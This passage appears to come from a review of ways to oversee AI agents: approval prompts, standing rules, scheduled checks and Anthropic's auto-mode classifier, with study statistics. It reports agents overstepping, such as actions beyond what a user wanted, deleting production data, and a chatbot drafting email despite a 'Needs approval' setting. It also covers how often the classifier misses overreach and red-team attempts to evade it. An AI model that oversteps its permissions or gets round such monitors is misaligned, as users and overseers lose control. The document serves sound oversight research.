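As a baseline, a program that always said yes would have been right 69.3% of the time, because people allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. The system did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had none of a person's earlier answers. With their answers to between one and four earlier tasks, it was right 77.7% of the time.

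The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave one of the two temporary answers to more than half of the requests. They were presumably least sure about these requests, so the system might do worse on them.

Wu and colleagues made the system more reliable by letting it decide only when it was confident. It was then right 94.4% of the time but decided only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave 741 for the person, which would be little relief to someone tired of answering prompts.

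Even a system that predicted people's choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A system trained on those answers would share the same data without asking. Wu and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and expect that people would still have to decide some requests themselves.

### Rules set in advance

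A standing rule avoids the guessing because the person states the answer before the agent starts. Yan compared standing rules with other ways of supervising an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overreached. One group was asked to approve each action, as described earlier. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For a third group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person.

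| | Approval of every action | Standing rules | Model first, then the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 35 | 44 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% | 53.9% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 66.8% | 46.1% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 129 seconds | 120 seconds |

People with standing rules saw fewer prompts but stopped less overreach than people asked to approve each action. Yan estimates the gap at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for the type and order of the actions. The time saved with standing rules was too small to distinguish from chance, but people write the rules only once, so longer use might make up for the time spent writing them.

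Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in all. Their rules settled 46 of these and blocked 31, a detection rate of 67.4%. The other 199 produced prompts, and people refused only 66 of them, or 33.2%. In the formula above:

(81.2% × 33.2%) + (18.8% × 67.4%) = 39.6%

The few rules that settled anything did slightly better than the people who judged each action. The loss came from the prompts that remained.

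It is unclear why people refused so few of those prompts. Approval fatigue doesn't fit, because this group had fewer prompts to answer. The prevalence of overreach doesn't fit either. About 52% of their prompts involved overreach, compared with 39% for people who saw every action, which should have made them more suspicious. Part of the difference may arise because the people most opposed to an action could have chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But even counting the rules' own decisions, this group let through 60.4% of overreach, compared with 40.3% for the group that was asked about every action.

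Yan had also added people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment ended. These additions don't explain the result, because the gap was 25 points in the original sample, though only 16 people in that sample had rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel the agent was already under control, so a prompt seemed like a formality. The study can't test this, but people in all three groups gave similarly high ratings of how much control they had.

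Both of the day's requests for private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without getting in the way of the task. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 later let the assistant read their private messages and 15 let it read their bank transactions. "Ask" was still a reasonable choice, because they didn't know in advance what the assistant would request. In the other three categories, "never" would have blocked actions that the task required.

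Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after several approvals of messages to the same person, a tool could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. For reversible actions, it could start a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The study did not test either idea.

A rule also has to be applied to the right actions. In the simulated day, Yan had sorted the actions by hand. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 software tools by what they could do. A "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

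The third group is the closest test of whether people judge better once the routine requests are gone. The model allowed eight harmless actions and sent each person the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Overreach made up 70% of their prompts, but these people blocked slightly less of it than those who answered all 18, so removing safe requests brought no visible gain in judgement. But the session lasted only a few minutes, so there was little fatigue to relieve. Developers who answer prompts all day might benefit more.

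### Checks at chosen points

People could also check the agent's progress now and then instead of approving individual actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for choosing when to stop an agent to minimize the user's total time on the task. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the start, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

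The model assigns a time to each of these steps. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = time to check step j + P(no error by j) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo steps m to j + T\*(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m between i and j, and T\* is the shortest expected time from a given point to the end. A computer can work backwards from the last step to find the best place for each check.

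In one of their tasks, the agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right, so it would get all eight right only 34% of the time. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, it redoes three steps in 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the check after step 4 saves no redoing and only shortens the search for the mistake.

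Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time on average when people checked along the way (229 seconds) than when they checked only at the end (265 seconds). Most of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. The time hardly changed when errors came in the middle and rose by 4.5% when they came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

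This is good evidence for checking early and more than once. It also fits the closer scrutiny that people give to an agent's plan. But the study didn't compare its schedule of checks with approving every action, so it can't show that a few checks are as safe as many prompts.

The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they check. In the preliminary study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The programmers in the smart-glasses experiment fixed only 39% of their silent defects, so with people like them, each check would achieve less than a schedule based only on time assumes.

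Counting only time also ignores harm that a later check cannot undo. If each step of a 16-step task has a 99.9% chance of success, the whole task succeeds 98.4% of the time, and extra checks would rarely save more time than they take. But if step 10 sends money to the wrong account, a check at the end comes too late. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, and want later versions to account for other factors, such as money and risk.

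### A model that reviews in the person's place

Automated review can remove nearly all prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen another default. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

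Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode describes the review. Some actions never reach the classifier, such as reading files and editing those inside the project, where developers can usually undo changes. For the rest, a fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage rechecks only what the first flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. A persuasive but false explanation from the agent therefore can't influence the classifier, though it might influence a person.

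In the experiment with the planted command, Anthropic also ran the classifier on the 1,053 commands that the testers saw. It blocked 937 of them (89%), compared with the testers' 143, and its rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, while theirs fell. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
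|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the testers had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, perhaps because the danger in the missed commands was harder to see. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, and here the two tended to miss the same commands.

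### What the classifier misses

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier did worse on real cases. In a test described in the engineering post, it let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

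The 17% isn't directly comparable to the testers' 86%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so a person had already noticed some of them in time. The sample couldn't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

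The false refusals matter too. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the full system blocked 0.4%. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, but it missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases. Applied to 1,000 requests of which 10 are unsafe, these rates give:

| | Unsafe requests stopped (of 10) | Safe requests stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9.3 | 84 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 4 |

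A tool could drop the second stage and send the 93 or so flagged requests to the person instead. To match the full system, the person would have to refuse 89% of the unsafe ones while approving almost all of the safe ones. Even the volunteers with the ledger refused only 76% of unsafe requests, and they also refused 14% of safe ones. For most requests, a second check by a model therefore seems more promising than one by a tired person.

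These rates come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and its staff may not work the way other users do. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also tested the classifier on artificial attacks built to get past it. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

In a second outside evaluation, no attempt to manipulate Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no review, so that test can't show much about what auto mode adds.

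Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action manually. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

### Why the figures from real sessions aren't a randomised test

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. It rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

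These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who work on production systems may keep manual approval, as Anthropic advises. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm, even if manual approval protected them just as well as auto mode, because there was more to damage. The bias could also run the other way if users of auto mode give the agent longer and riskier tasks.

Another problem is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones. At 6.3%, 63 of those would involve serious harm. If the system flagged 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, 2.4% of them would also be 63, and the two modes would be equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

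The grades came from a model too, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with them. The gap held at every severity level the company tested, which makes it less likely to depend on one cut-off, but the problems above remain. To settle the question, Anthropic could randomly assign new accounts to manual approval or auto mode by default, then compare serious harm across all their sessions, flagged or not.

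### What products offer

Few of these designs are available to people who use agents today. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counted the controls in 21 commercial systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written rules. The paper claims that no commercial system uses a model to check whether an action fits what the user wants, but auto mode appears to do this.

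Its argument for keeping people involved is stronger. Instructions leave out some facts about what a user wants, and no model can recover them, however capable. A rule that lets an agent read only one folder also needs no interpretation. But many developers write much broader rules, and auto mode ignores those that would let an agent run arbitrary code.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Twelve of the proposals tried to spare people effort, for instance by predicting their rules or letting them write rules in plain language. Twelve enforced permissions without leaving the decision to a model, and eleven used mathematically precise rules, but none of the proposals did all three.

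In late May and early June 2026, the commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automated reviewer that users could turn on or off only for all tools at once.

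The Claude chatbot let people set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A person who chose that setting would reasonably think that nothing could happen without a prompt, and would have no reason to check for actions taken without one.

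People also need a way to take permissions back, because circumstances change. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this. Most of the commercial products did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, did not. Once a session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, it kept that permission, even if the user reopened the session later. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, people could withdraw it for good only through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app.
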